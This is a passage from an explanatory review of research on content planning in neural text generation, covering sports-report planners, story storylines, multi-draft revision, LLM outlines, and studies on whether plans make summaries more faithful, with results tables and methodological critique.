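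Both systems use the same planning unit, the paragraph plan. Each paragraph plan names a player, a team, a half-inning (one team's turn at bat) or a combination of these, and lists all the statistics for them. Software generates the possible paragraph plans for a game, and the planner picks from this list. The writing network then selects which of the listed statistics to mention.

As with FROST's two formats, both planners can use the data and the earlier plans, but only the sequential one can also use the text already written. This could matter for texts like the report on a Royals–Orioles game, where the journalist wrote both the first and third paragraphs about the pitcher Brad Keller. The two paragraphs have identical plans but very different text. A planner that can use the text of the first paragraph has a better basis for deciding whether Keller needs another.

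The systems also differ in how they turn plans into text. The macro planner passes its complete plan to a separately trained encoder-decoder, which writes the report from the plan alone. In the sequential model, the decoder attends only to the current paragraph's plan and receives a single vector summarising the earlier paragraphs.

People can read the sequential plans of Puduppully and colleagues, since each choice is an item from the list. The researchers call the plans latent because the right choice is unknown during training, and a helper network infers it from the human-written report, as in the advertisement generator of Shao and colleagues. Learning to infer these choices from scratch would be very hard, so the researchers also guided the helper with plans that software had extracted by matching names. The planner and the writer train together, so training also uses errors in the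 text to correct the planner.

The table includes two variants that help explain the results. One adds length control to the macro system, which originally lacked the sequential model's setting for paragraph length. The other trains the sequential model's planner and writer separately, as in the macro system. All the scores count repeated facts, so they aren't comparable with the earlier RotoWire scores for record plans.

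| Dataset | System | Stated facts the data support | Content selection (F1) | Content ordering | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLB | Macro | 94.4% | 46.8 | 21.8 | 12.6 |
| | Macro with length control | 93.7% | 44.2 | 21.6 | 12.3 |
| | Sequential | 95.9% | 47.8 | 22.7 | 14.3 |
| | Sequential, trained separately | 95.9% | 45.6 | 21.3 | 14.0 |
| RotoWire | Macro | 97.6% | 42.9 | 17.7 | 15.5 |
| | Macro with length control | 97.2% | 38.2 | 15.8 | 16.5 |
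| | Sequential | 97.6% | 39.9 | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| | Sequential, trained separately | 97.5% | 38.9 | 16.1 | 16.6 |

The sequential model did better on baseball, and the original macro system selected and ordered content better on basketball. Puduppully and colleagues attribute this to basketball reports being formulaic, while baseball reports vary much more. A basketball report usually opens with the result, goes through the top scorers and ends with the next game, so a planner can predict the whole sequence from the data.

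That explanation is plausible, but length control matters too. The macro system loses its lead on basketball once it has the same length control as the sequential model.

The fairest test of timing compares the macro system with length control to the separately trained sequential model. The sequential model scores higher on content selection, by 1.4 points on baseball and 0.7 on basketball, and the ordering scores differ by only 0.3 points in either direction. Planning after each paragraph therefore seems to have a small effect by itself, with a somewhat larger benefit on baseball, where the share of supported facts was also 2.2 points higher. The networks differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't completely isolate timing.

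Human raters didn't clearly prefer one system either. They compared pairs of reports, and each system's score is the percentage of comparisons in which its report was judged better minus the percentage in which it was judged worse. The sequential model scored higher than the original macro system for coherence on baseball (22.5 vs. 15.0) and basketball (20.7 vs. 7.3), but lower for conciseness on baseball (2.5 vs. 22.5). With only 20 games per dataset, none of these differences was significant.

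### Why did the sequential model need less data?

The gap was far larger when training data was scarce. With a tenth of the training games, 85.7% of the sequential model's stated facts were correct on baseball and 92.1% on basketball, compared with 57.5% and 47.1% for the macro system. On a German version of RotoWire with only 242 training games, the sequential model scored 91.8% and the macro system 49.7%. But a bug made the German extraction program skip number records, so the German result is probably weak evidence of whether the statistics were right.

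This advantage may come mostly from giving the writing network one paragraph plan at a time, rather than from when the planning happens. A macro plan for a baseball game runs to more than 3,000 tokens, and a network that receives it all at once has to learn which part belongs to which paragraph. The sequential model's writing network doesn't have to learn this. A system that completed the whole plan in advance but still passed it on paragraph by paragraph would probably keep much of the benefit.

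The sequential model repeated itself even though it had access to the earlier text. In a report on a game between the Cardinals and the Brewers, it generated two consecutive paragraphs beginning "The Cardinals have won four of five". The second adds that this included "a three-game sweep by the Brewers", although according to an earlier paragraph the Cardinals had just avoided a three-game sweep. The software had a rule against choosing the same paragraph plan twice in a row, yet the printed plan lists the Cardinals in two consecutive entries here.

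The macro system also repeated itself. Its plan for a game between the Rays and the Red Sox lists the top of the fifth inning twice, and the report describes the same Red Sox rally in two paragraphs. In this case, a reader could have spotted the repeat in the plan and deleted it before the system wrote the report.

### Stories with one word per sentence

Story planners usually have much less input to work from. *Plan-and-Write* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2019) generated five-sentence stories from a title, using recurrent encoder-decoders and about 98,000 human-written stories. Its plan, called a storyline, has one word for each sentence. In the human-written story "The Bike Accident", Carrie sneaks rides on her sister's bike, gets nervous on a hill, crashes and cuts her leg. The storyline extracted from it is "Carrie, bike, sneak, nervous, leg".

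The static scheme predicts all five words from the title, then writes the story. The dynamic scheme alternates between predicting a word and writing a sentence, and each new word depends on the title, the sentences so far and the previous word. Crowd workers compared the two schemes on 300 titles:

| Question | Preferred dynamic | Preferred static |
|---|---|---|
| Which story fits the title better? | 21.5% | 38.0% |
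| Which is more coherent? | 28.3% | 49.5% |
| Which is more interesting? | 34.4% | 42.6% |
| Which is better overall? | 30.1% | 50.1% |

The stories for the title "The Virus" show how an incremental plan can drift. The static storyline was "work, fix, called, found, day". In its story, someone gets a computer virus, fails to fix it and calls a repair company, which finds it. The dynamic storyline was "computer, use, anywhere, house, found". In its story, someone is working on a computer, then can't find it, searches the house and finds it. Each sentence follows loosely from the one before, but the virus never appears. The dynamic scheme's last sentences also repeated earlier ones more than those of a similar model without a plan.

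A fixed storyline has the opposite weakness, because it can't change when the text makes the next step implausible. In one story from the static scheme, Joe goes to buy glasses, has no money, finds a pair he likes and buys them. The paper doesn't print the storyline, but a planned purchase would explain the mistake. A planner with access to the sentence about Joe having no money could have had him borrow some or go home.

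The preference for static planning is clear, but timing may not fully explain it, because the two schemes use different networks. The static one writes the whole story in one go with all five words in its input, while the dynamic one writes each sentence from a single new word and the earlier text. Yao and colleagues also compared each scheme with a similar model without a plan. Readers preferred the dynamic scheme to its counterpart by 42.9% to 27.0%, and the static scheme to its counterpart by 40.9% to 34.2%. Planning helped the dynamic scheme more, which suggests some of the static scheme's lead came from a better underlying network.

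Differences between the tasks may explain why late planning did worse here than on baseball. The sequential game planner always chooses from events in the game, so even a poor choice is on topic, whereas the dynamic story planner can choose any word and has only a short title to guide it. Predicting five words in advance is also much easier than predicting 15 paragraphs, so fixing the plan early, as the static scheme does, is less risky for stories.

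### Letting people go back

*Plan, Write, and Revise* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Feng and Peng, 2019) builds an interactive system on the static scheme. A user can change the storyline or the sentences, return to an earlier point and have the system regenerate what follows. For each version, 30 crowd workers had five minutes to write a story, and other workers rated the stories from 1 to 5.

| What the user could change | Overall quality | Coherence of causes and timing |
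|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.34 | 2.54 |
| Storyline only | 3.21 | 3.65 |
| Sentences only | 3.70 | 4.24 |
| Storyline and sentences | 3.54 | 3.83 |
| Every second sentence, plus the system's latest one (no storyline) | 3.55 | 3.81 |

Editing only the storyline helped a lot, but less than editing the sentences. The system often ignored unusual storyline phrases, which frustrated many users. Being able to edit both was no better than editing the sentences alone, perhaps because five minutes was too short to learn both controls.

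In the version in the last row, users took turns with the system and couldn't change earlier sentences. Its stories were about as good overall as those from the version with full control, but less coherent than those from users who could edit any sentence. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues take this as evidence that going back helps people keep a story consistent. But the turn-taking version also had no storyline, so either difference could explain the lower coherence.

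### One plan, several drafts

A program can also go back over its own text. PAIR, the system of Hua and Wang that plans with keyphrases and their positions, keeps a global plan but writes five drafts from it. A BERT model makes the plan, and a BART encoder-decoder does the writing:

1. The software lays out a template with each keyphrase in its planned position and blanks everywhere else.
2. BART reads the prompt, the keyphrases and the template, and writes a complete draft. It does this three times, and the software keeps the version that a small language model, GPT-2, finds most probable.
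3. The software blanks out the 80% of tokens to which BART gave the lowest probabilities, and the result becomes the next template.
4. BART writes a new draft. The share of blanks falls to 60%, 40% and 20% in later rounds, and the fifth draft is final.

Ordinary decoding never revises a word after writing it. In PAIR, BART's encoder reads all that remains of the previous draft, so a later sentence can influence the wording of an earlier one. BART rewrites the full text each time, so it can also insert or remove words.

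Rewriting the drafts improved them modestly. From the first draft to the last, BLEU rose from 34.1 to 36.1 on arguments, from 22.2 to 23.1 on opinion articles and from 33.5 to 34.4 on news reports. Judges preferred the final version in 52.7% of comparisons on both arguments and opinion articles, and preferred the first draft in 33.3% of comparisons on arguments and 30.7% on opinion articles. Most rewrites introduced new content, for example by changing "a research fellow" to "a graduate student". In news and opinion articles, the rewriting often replaced numbers and times with wrong ones.

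The plan never changes, so these drafts can smooth the wording around a badly placed keyphrase but can't move the phrase to a better sentence. Hua and Wang found that the planner often put keyphrases in the wrong positions. The BLEU scores above don't reflect these errors because they come from plans extracted from the human texts. When PAIR used its own plans, its lead over a BART model given the same keyphrases without a plan was smaller, and on opinion articles the two had similar BLEU scores.

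### Outlines for large language models

Current systems for long texts usually prompt a large language model to write an outline and then the text. Most of these models are decoder-only, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GPT-oss-120b from the studies below. GPT-4o and Claude are almost certainly decoder-only too, though OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published their designs. In these systems the outline is ordinary text in the prompt, so the system can revise it at any point.

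Some systems, such as *STORYTELLER* (2025), fix the plot points of a story and then follow them strictly. *STORYTELLER* also reads the previous block of text while writing each new one, but only to keep the style consistent.

*WebWeaver* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025) uses two agents to write long research reports from web pages. A planning agent alternates between searching the web and improving an outline, in which each section cites the evidence it will need. A second agent then writes the report one section at a time from the finished outline. This is still global planning, because the outline can change in response to new evidence but not in response to the text being written.

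Li and colleagues tested whether revising outlines improves the reports written from them. They took questions for which the planner had produced three versions of the outline and wrote a report from each version, with Claude Sonnet 4 running the agents. From the first version to the third, the reports' scores rose from 48.9 to 50.8 for comprehensiveness and from 46.3 to 48.4 for insight. A judge model's ratings of the outlines themselves rose much more, from 81.9 to 92.3.

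The later outlines were also based on more searching, so this test can't separate the benefit of revising an outline from that of having more evidence. It would be fairer to collect all the evidence first, then write one report from a single-pass outline and another from a revised one.

Another of their tests supports the idea that a writer can benefit from working on one part at a time, even when the plan is fixed. The writing agent received either all the evidence at every step or only the evidence cited for the current section. Giving it only the current section's evidence raised its insight score from 42.7 to 50.0 and its readability score from 43.8 to 49.8. These gains are larger than those from revising the outline, and they don't require any planning during writing.

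### Planning while writing

*Beyond Outlining* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) goes further and mixes planning with writing. Its system treats the whole text as one task and splits it into smaller tasks of three types: finding information, reasoning and writing. It carries out a task as soon as the task is small enough and everything it depends on is finished. If the second chapter of a story depends on the first, the system finishes the first before dividing the second into scenes. It can therefore settle the broad structure early and the details later, which is a sensible compromise between the two kinds of planning.

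They tested the system on story prompts with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared the 2,000-word stories in pairs. The table shows scores calculated from its verdicts (higher is better). Agents' Room is a 2024 system that plans the whole story before writing it.

| Version | GPT-4o, plot | GPT-4o, overall | Claude, plot | Claude, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
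| Agents' Room | 1.04 | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| Full system | 1.47 | 2.14 | 2.02 | 2.85 |
| Whole plan in one step | 1.31 | 1.10 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| Planning while writing, without task types | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.51 |

The full system did much better overall than the version that made its whole plan in one step. Of these experiments, this comparison comes closest to testing the timing of planning in large language models, but the two versions also differ in how detailed their plans are, because the full system keeps splitting tasks into smaller ones. With GPT-4o, the plot score barely changed, while the score for language use rose from 1.19 to 2.23. If the main benefit came from adapting the plot to the text, the plot score would probably have risen more.

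The version in the last row still planned while writing, but its instructions didn't distinguish between the types of task, and it did worse than the version with a fixed plan. So planning while writing isn't enough by itself to beat a fixed plan.

The full system's advantage seems to grow with length. At 2,000 words, the judge rated it about level with Agents' Room on more than half of the prompts, and its lead grew at 4,000 and 8,000 words. This may be partly because Agents' Room always divides a story into five parts, from exposition to resolution, so each part has to become very long. A fixed outline with more parts might have done better on the longer stories.

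These results also depend heavily on judge models. In earlier work, the story judge's verdicts correlated with human ones at 0.62, which is reasonable, but the judge could still be biased towards longer or more elaborate writing. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that repeated planning takes more computation.

A later comparison of seven writing systems found no single best approach. *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs* (Song, 2026) tested four systems that make outlines and three that don't, all with the same DeepSeek model, on single chapters, sets of chapters and whole books. SuperWriter, which plans in paragraphs with strict word counts, came first on single chapters when length mattered, but its advantage shrank on whole books. The outlines' ranking matched that of the finished texts only moderately, so a better outline didn't reliably lead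 to a better text.

The evidence is weak because the same model wrote and judged the texts, and Song scored finished writing for only six samples. The systems also worked backwards from existing texts instead of planning new ones, and none of the comparisons varied the timing of the planning.

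## Does planning make the text more accurate?

A plan could make a text more accurate by separating the choice of facts from the choice of words. Suppose a model has written "Walsall have signed Falkirk defender Leahy on a". It may finish with a familiar phrase such as "two-year deal" or "free transfer", whether or not the article supports it. A model that lists its names and numbers first chooses them before it has a sentence to complete, so it should be less prone to this error. Narayan and colleagues gave this as one reason for using entity chains in FROST. They also hoped that having the full list available would help the model match events to the right people.

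The training data limits this benefit, because a model trained on plans with unsupported names learns to invent names while planning. In the Walsall example, PEGASUS wrote without a plan that the club had signed "Paddy Leahy", while FROST invented the name "Liam Leahy" in its plan and then used it in the summary. Six versions of the two models, four of which planned, gave the player four different first names, none of them Luke, the name in the reference summary.

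### FROST chose better names but wasn't reliably more faithful

Even when nobody edited the plans, the names, dates and numbers in FROST's summaries were closer to those in human-written summaries. Entity F1, which measures this match, rose from 81.2 to 83.6 on summaries of chat conversations and from 61.9 to 63.4 on summaries of US congressional bills. Entity F1 doesn't compare a summary with its source, but on XSum, Narayan and colleagues also checked the summaries against the articles. In this table, entailment is the average probability a classifier gave that the article supports the summary, and human raters scored faithfulness from 1 to 5.

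| Entities in the reference | Planning | Entity F1 | Entity precision | Entailment | Human faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the article | None (PEGASUS) | 60.9 | 0.800 | 0.613 | 4.20 |
| | From fine-tuning | 62.0 | 0.770 | 0.606 | 4.22 |
| | From pretraining | 63.0 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 4.13 |
| Some not in the article | None (PEGASUS) | 50.2 | 0.361 | 0.402 | 3.15 |
| | From fine-tuning | 51.3 | 0.317 | 0.379 | 3.11 |
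| | From pretraining | 52.1 | 0.357 | 0.371 | 3.31 |

Planning raised entity F1 in both groups, but it lowered entity precision and entailment. Some human ratings rose and others fell, and none of the differences was significant. FROST had become better at imitating the human writers, who often used names and numbers that were not in the article.

Cleaner training data seems to have helped at least as much as planning. When PEGASUS was trained on the filtered XSum data without any planning, its human ratings rose from 4.20 to 4.39 and from 3.15 to 3.37. These differences weren't significant either, but entity precision rose clearly, from 0.361 to 0.501 in the harder group. Developers need entity chains to filter the data this way, but the model doesn't have to write them.

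### Plans for stories

Grenander and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether planning reduces hallucination and found no clear benefit. They fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a decoder-only model with 3.8 billion parameters, on SQuALITY's short stories and SummScreen's television transcripts. They compared a version that did not plan with end-to-end and multitask versions that used question-answer plans, event plans, or event plans with questions attached. They also tried LongT5, the encoder-decoder from the blueprint study, but its summaries were very poor.

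Two of the researchers doubted the automatic scores, so they read five SQuALITY stories and checked the summaries by hand. They split each summary into minimal claims and counted how many the story supported (faithfulness). They also measured the share of the story's main events that the summary covered (coverage) and the share of plan items that appeared in the summary (grounding).

| Plan | Training | Faithfulness | Coverage | Grounding |
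|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.33% | 46.82% | – |
| Questions and answers | End-to-end | 67.99% | 36.82% | 70.00% |
| | Multitask | 78.41% | 56.36% | 14.00% |
| Events | End-to-end | 74.09% | 43.15% | 91.68% |
| | Multitask | 74.15% | 57.01% | 71.92% |
| Events with questions | End-to-end | 71.26% | 37.71% | 97.78% |
| | Multitask | 77.39% | 64.10% | 64.79% |
| Events, supplied by Claude | End-to-end | 84.57% | 74.19% | 87.77% |

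Excluding the last row, four of the six planning models were less faithful than the model without a plan, and the other two were slightly more faithful. The end-to-end model with event plans included almost 92% of the items in its plans, but a model that closely follows a faulty plan repeats the plan's mistakes.

The most faithful of these six models included only 14% of its plan items in its summaries. Its summaries don't depend on its plans, so following them can't have made it more accurate. If the three-point gain over no plan is real, it probably came from learning to write plans as an extra task.

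The end-to-end models had low coverage because, as in the blueprint study, long plans sometimes left little room for the summary. With question-answer plans, the summary was sometimes almost a copy of the plan.

### What if the plan is right?

Grenander and colleagues replaced the small model's event plans with plans written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Faithfulness rose to 84.57%, about six points above the best of the other models, and coverage rose by ten points. Better plans seem to lead to better summaries.

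However, Claude wrote these plans from the reference summaries, so they gave the small model the events a human writer had chosen, information no real system would have. They also kept the small model from writing an overlong plan of its own. The coverage score in particular shows how well the model can do with an almost ideal plan, not how well it would do with a plan from a stronger planner that saw only the story.

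Even then, about 15% of the claims were false, although more than 98% of the plan statements the researchers checked were correct. A simple formula shows how this can happen:

faithfulness = g · a + (1 − g) · u

Here *g* is the share of the summary's claims that come from the plan, *a* is the accuracy of those claims, and *u* is the accuracy of the claims the model adds. If *a* is 0.98 and *u* is 0.75, the accuracy without a plan, then *g* must be about 0.4 to produce the observed result. More than half of the claims would then be the model's own additions. This estimate is rough, but it fits the researchers' observation that the model tended to follow the plan at first and then start inventing claims. The model also had to supply the details that event plans omit.

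Ratings of five stories can't establish small differences, and SQuALITY has only 50 stories for training, each with four summaries. The study also reports no results for incremental planning, the most faithful design in the blueprint study. The researchers tried a version that alternated between event statements and sentences, but dropped it because it scored poorly.

### Which faithfulness score?

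Grenander and colleagues were right to distrust the automatic scores. They used three. AlignScore checks whether some passage of the source supports each sentence. QAFactEval generates questions from the summary and compares the answers found in the summary with those found in the source. FineSurE has a language model, here Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check the summary's key facts. These are some of the SQuALITY results:

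| System | AlignScore | QAFactEval | FineSurE | Human faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 53.2 | 1.83 | 66.3 | 75.3% |
| Question-answer plans, end-to-end | 57.3 | 1.75 | 63.4 | 68.0% |
| Event plans, end-to-end | 52.4 | 1.63 | 61.3 | 74.1% |
| Event plans supplied by Claude | 50.0 | 1.97 | 71.9 | 84.6% |
| Claude's own summaries | 59.8 | 1.42 | 91.8 | – |

Among the Phi models, the one with end-to-end question-answer plans had the highest AlignScore but the worst human rating, while the one with Claude's plans had the lowest AlignScore but the best human rating. A researcher who used only AlignScore would have concluded that question-answer plans help and Claude's nearly perfect plans do harm. Claude's own summaries had the best AlignScore in the study but the worst QAFactEval score.

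FineSurE agreed with the readers much more closely, ranking the five systems they rated most faithful in the same order. But Claude was also the judge here, so the 91.8 it gave its own summaries may be inflated, and the comparison with readers covers only five stories.

Scores that compare a text with its source can also penalise good writing that adds information from elsewhere. *Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning* tested summaries of scientific papers for general readers. On one dataset, the human-written summaries scored 45.1 on SummaC, another entailment-based score, while summaries from a model without a plan scored 64.1. The human writers had added explanations that weren't in the papers. When the scoring software could also look for support in Wikipedia, the human summaries scored 81.9 and the model's 69.7.

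### Tying the plan to its sources

Planning looks more useful when each plan item comes from a particular place in the source. In *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations*, Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues (2024) trained LongT5 to answer AQuaMuSe queries from ten web passages and cite a passage after each sentence. They compared two ways of making plans that consist of questions without answers.

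In one version, the model writes the questions freely. In the other, software first generates up to five questions from each passage and adds them to the input, and the model builds its plan by copying some of them. For a text about the pulmonary veins, the model might copy questions about the name of the veins that carry oxygenated blood to the heart (from passage 5), the part of the heart they drain into (passage 1) and the circulation they belong to (passage 5).

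Human raters checked the citations in 50 answers per system. The last two columns are automatic scores for how well the cited passages and the whole input, respectively, support the answers.

| Plan | Fully supported sentences | Unsupported sentences | Support from cited passages | Support from the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.91% | 46.91% | 72.64 | 86.73 |
| Freely written questions | 49.41% | 43.64% | 74.16 | 88.05 |
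| Copied questions | 58.28% | 36.90% | 74.35 | 88.01 |

Copied questions raised the share of fully supported sentences by more than 11 points and did significantly better with raters than either alternative. Freely written questions added only 2.5 points.

One likely reason is that copying limits what the model can plan. When it writes questions freely, it can write one about the year *Cutting for Stone* won the Man Booker Prize, even if no passage mentions a prize and the book never won it. Software that generates questions from the passages is unlikely to produce that question for the model to copy. In an automatic check, 98% of the copied questions were answerable from the cited passages, compared with 92% of the freely written ones.

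A copied question also directs the model to a passage that contains the answer, but the finished sentence may not come from that passage. When Fierro and colleagues left out the written citations and instead traced each sentence to a passage through its question, the automatic citation score fell from 74.35 to 63.79. The better citations didn't come from following the plan more closely, since individual sentences answered about 80% of the copied questions, compared with 94% of the freely written ones.

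The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copying, either. The model with copied questions had up to 50 extra questions in its input, which may have helped it find the important content. Its ROUGE-L score was more than nine points higher than either other system's. Removing questions that the passages couldn't answer also raised the citation score of the freely written plans from 74.16 to 81.25.

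A sentence can be faithful to the input but cite the wrong passage, so better citations don't necessarily mean better faithfulness. The automatic score for support from the whole input barely changed, which suggests that much of the improvement may have come from matching sentences to passages rather than from making fewer false claims.

Readers also rated the freely planning model's citations better than ChatGPT's on two other question-answering datasets (88% fully supported, compared with 77%). That test didn't include a LongT5 model without a plan, so the advantage may come from training on citations rather than from planning. Across all three datasets, the planning model's answers were correct less often than ChatGPT's.

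### The same items, listed or marked

Hospital summaries offer a cleaner test because the selected content stays the same while its link to the source changes. In *SPEER*, Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter language models to summarise a patient's stay from the clinical notes. A separate classifier chose the important diagnoses, treatments and tests, which the researchers either listed in the prompt or marked where they occur in the notes. In the full SPEER system, the model also plans incrementally: before writing each sentence, it copies the marked items it will use.

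These are the results for one of the models, Zephyr, on recent hospital records. The last column is an automatic score designed for clinical summaries, and higher is better.

| Guidance | Important items covered | Items not found in the notes | Sentence faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 17.6% | 0.570 |
| List in the prompt | 58.2% | 15.2% | 0.554 |
| Marked in the notes | 57.4% | 14.7% | 0.673 |
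| Marked, and copied before each sentence | 58.8% | 12.2% | 0.666 |

The list improved coverage but slightly lowered sentence faithfulness. Marking the same items in the notes raised faithfulness considerably, and planning each sentence then reduced the number of invented items. With the other model, Mistral, the list raised the share of invented items from 12.6% to 15.1% on average across three test sets, while SPEER cut it to 7.8%.

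Adams and colleagues suspect that a model given a list of names focuses on the names and gives too little weight to how the notes use them. It might mention the right drug but give the wrong reason for it. FROST's entity chains could cause the same error, since they also give names without context. No clinicians rated Adams and colleagues' summaries, so the result depends on automatic scores.

*Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) goes further. Its method selects passages from the source, assigns them to planned sentences, and then writes each sentence in turn from its assigned passages. The source of each sentence is therefore known before the model writes it.

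Tying the plan to the source can also help without any training. In *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning*, Du, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked Llama and Qwen models to pick out 30 important sentences, then write a summary based only on those. For Qwen3-8B on long government reports, this raised SummaC from 48.0 to 65.7, but FActScore, the share of claims that a judge model rates as supported by the source, rose only from 90.0 to 91.1. On meeting transcripts, SummaC barely changed, while FActScore rose from 81.6 to 86.3.

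Part of the SummaC gain probably comes from copying the source more closely. Selecting sentences with LexRank, a simple method from 2004, also raised SummaC on the government reports, to 59.0, while FActScore fell slightly. Selecting the sentences and writing the summary in a single step was less reliable, and lowered both scores for Qwen3-8B on the government reports.

### Do stronger models benefit?

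Researchers studying stronger models have mostly prompted them to plan instead of training them on plans, so these studies don't directly replicate the work on stories. Their results are not encouraging. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) compared eight prompting strategies for GPT-4.1 on eight datasets. In one strategy, the model first wrote a short plan covering the summary's purpose, style and main information. In another, it first wrote questions and answers. Neither strategy reliably made the summaries more faithful than a plain request did.

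GPT-5, which reasons internally before it answers, had the best automatic faithfulness scores in that study. But it is a different model from GPT-4.1, so the reasoning may not be what raised the scores. Yuan and Zhang also found that letting such models reason for longer could make their summaries less consistent with the source. As in the work on stories, the scoring was a problem, because the judge model rated faithfulness higher than people did.

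*A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization (2026)* found that, across 28 models, reasoning made summaries more complete and concise but not more faithful. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 93.9% for faithfulness, and the ordinary version scored 95.3%. Reasoning isn't strictly a text plan, but the pattern resembles FROST's, with better content selection and no gain in accuracy.

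Asking a model to find evidence for its claims before it writes may improve accuracy a little. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet (2026)*, models listed the three to five most important claims in a document, found support for each, and then wrote the summary. Human-written summaries still won on faithfulness, but their win rate fell from 0.68 to 0.65.

### Why do the studies disagree?

Planning helped Fierro and colleagues but not Grenander and colleagues. Their tasks explain this better than model size, since their models have 3 billion and 3.8 billion parameters. A web passage often states an answer in one place, while a story may only imply it over several scenes, so a plan item is harder to tie to a source in a story. The amount of training data also differs, with 6,599 examples for AQuaMuSe and only 50 stories for SQuALITY.

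The results for freely written plans don't conflict much. These plans gave a gain of 2.5 points in the citation study and no consistent gain on stories. The large gain came from copied questions, which nobody tested on the stories.

The strongest evidence for freely written plans comes from *Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning*. Its models, based on Mistral-7B, planned questions that the summary's explanations should answer. On a science news dataset, VeriScore, which checks claims against outside knowledge, rose from 0.56 without a plan to 0.71. A rebuilt version of the multitask blueprint model reached 0.62. Raters who didn't know which system wrote each summary also preferred both planning models to the model without a plan, although they judged only 15 documents.

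These models had over 33,000 training examples on science news, and GPT-4o wrote the questions for their training plans. The choice of questions also mattered. When plans were based on randomly chosen parts of the reference summaries, VeriScore fell to between 0.47 and 0.48, below the score without a plan.

Grenander and colleagues are therefore probably right that teaching a small model to plan doesn't by itself make its story summaries more faithful. But their results don't show that this holds for other tasks, or for plans that the model has to take from the source. On the television transcripts, their end-to-end question-answer model scored higher than the model without a plan on all three automatic measures of faithfulness. They suspect that its very short summaries inflated at least the FineSurE score, but they had people check only the story summaries.
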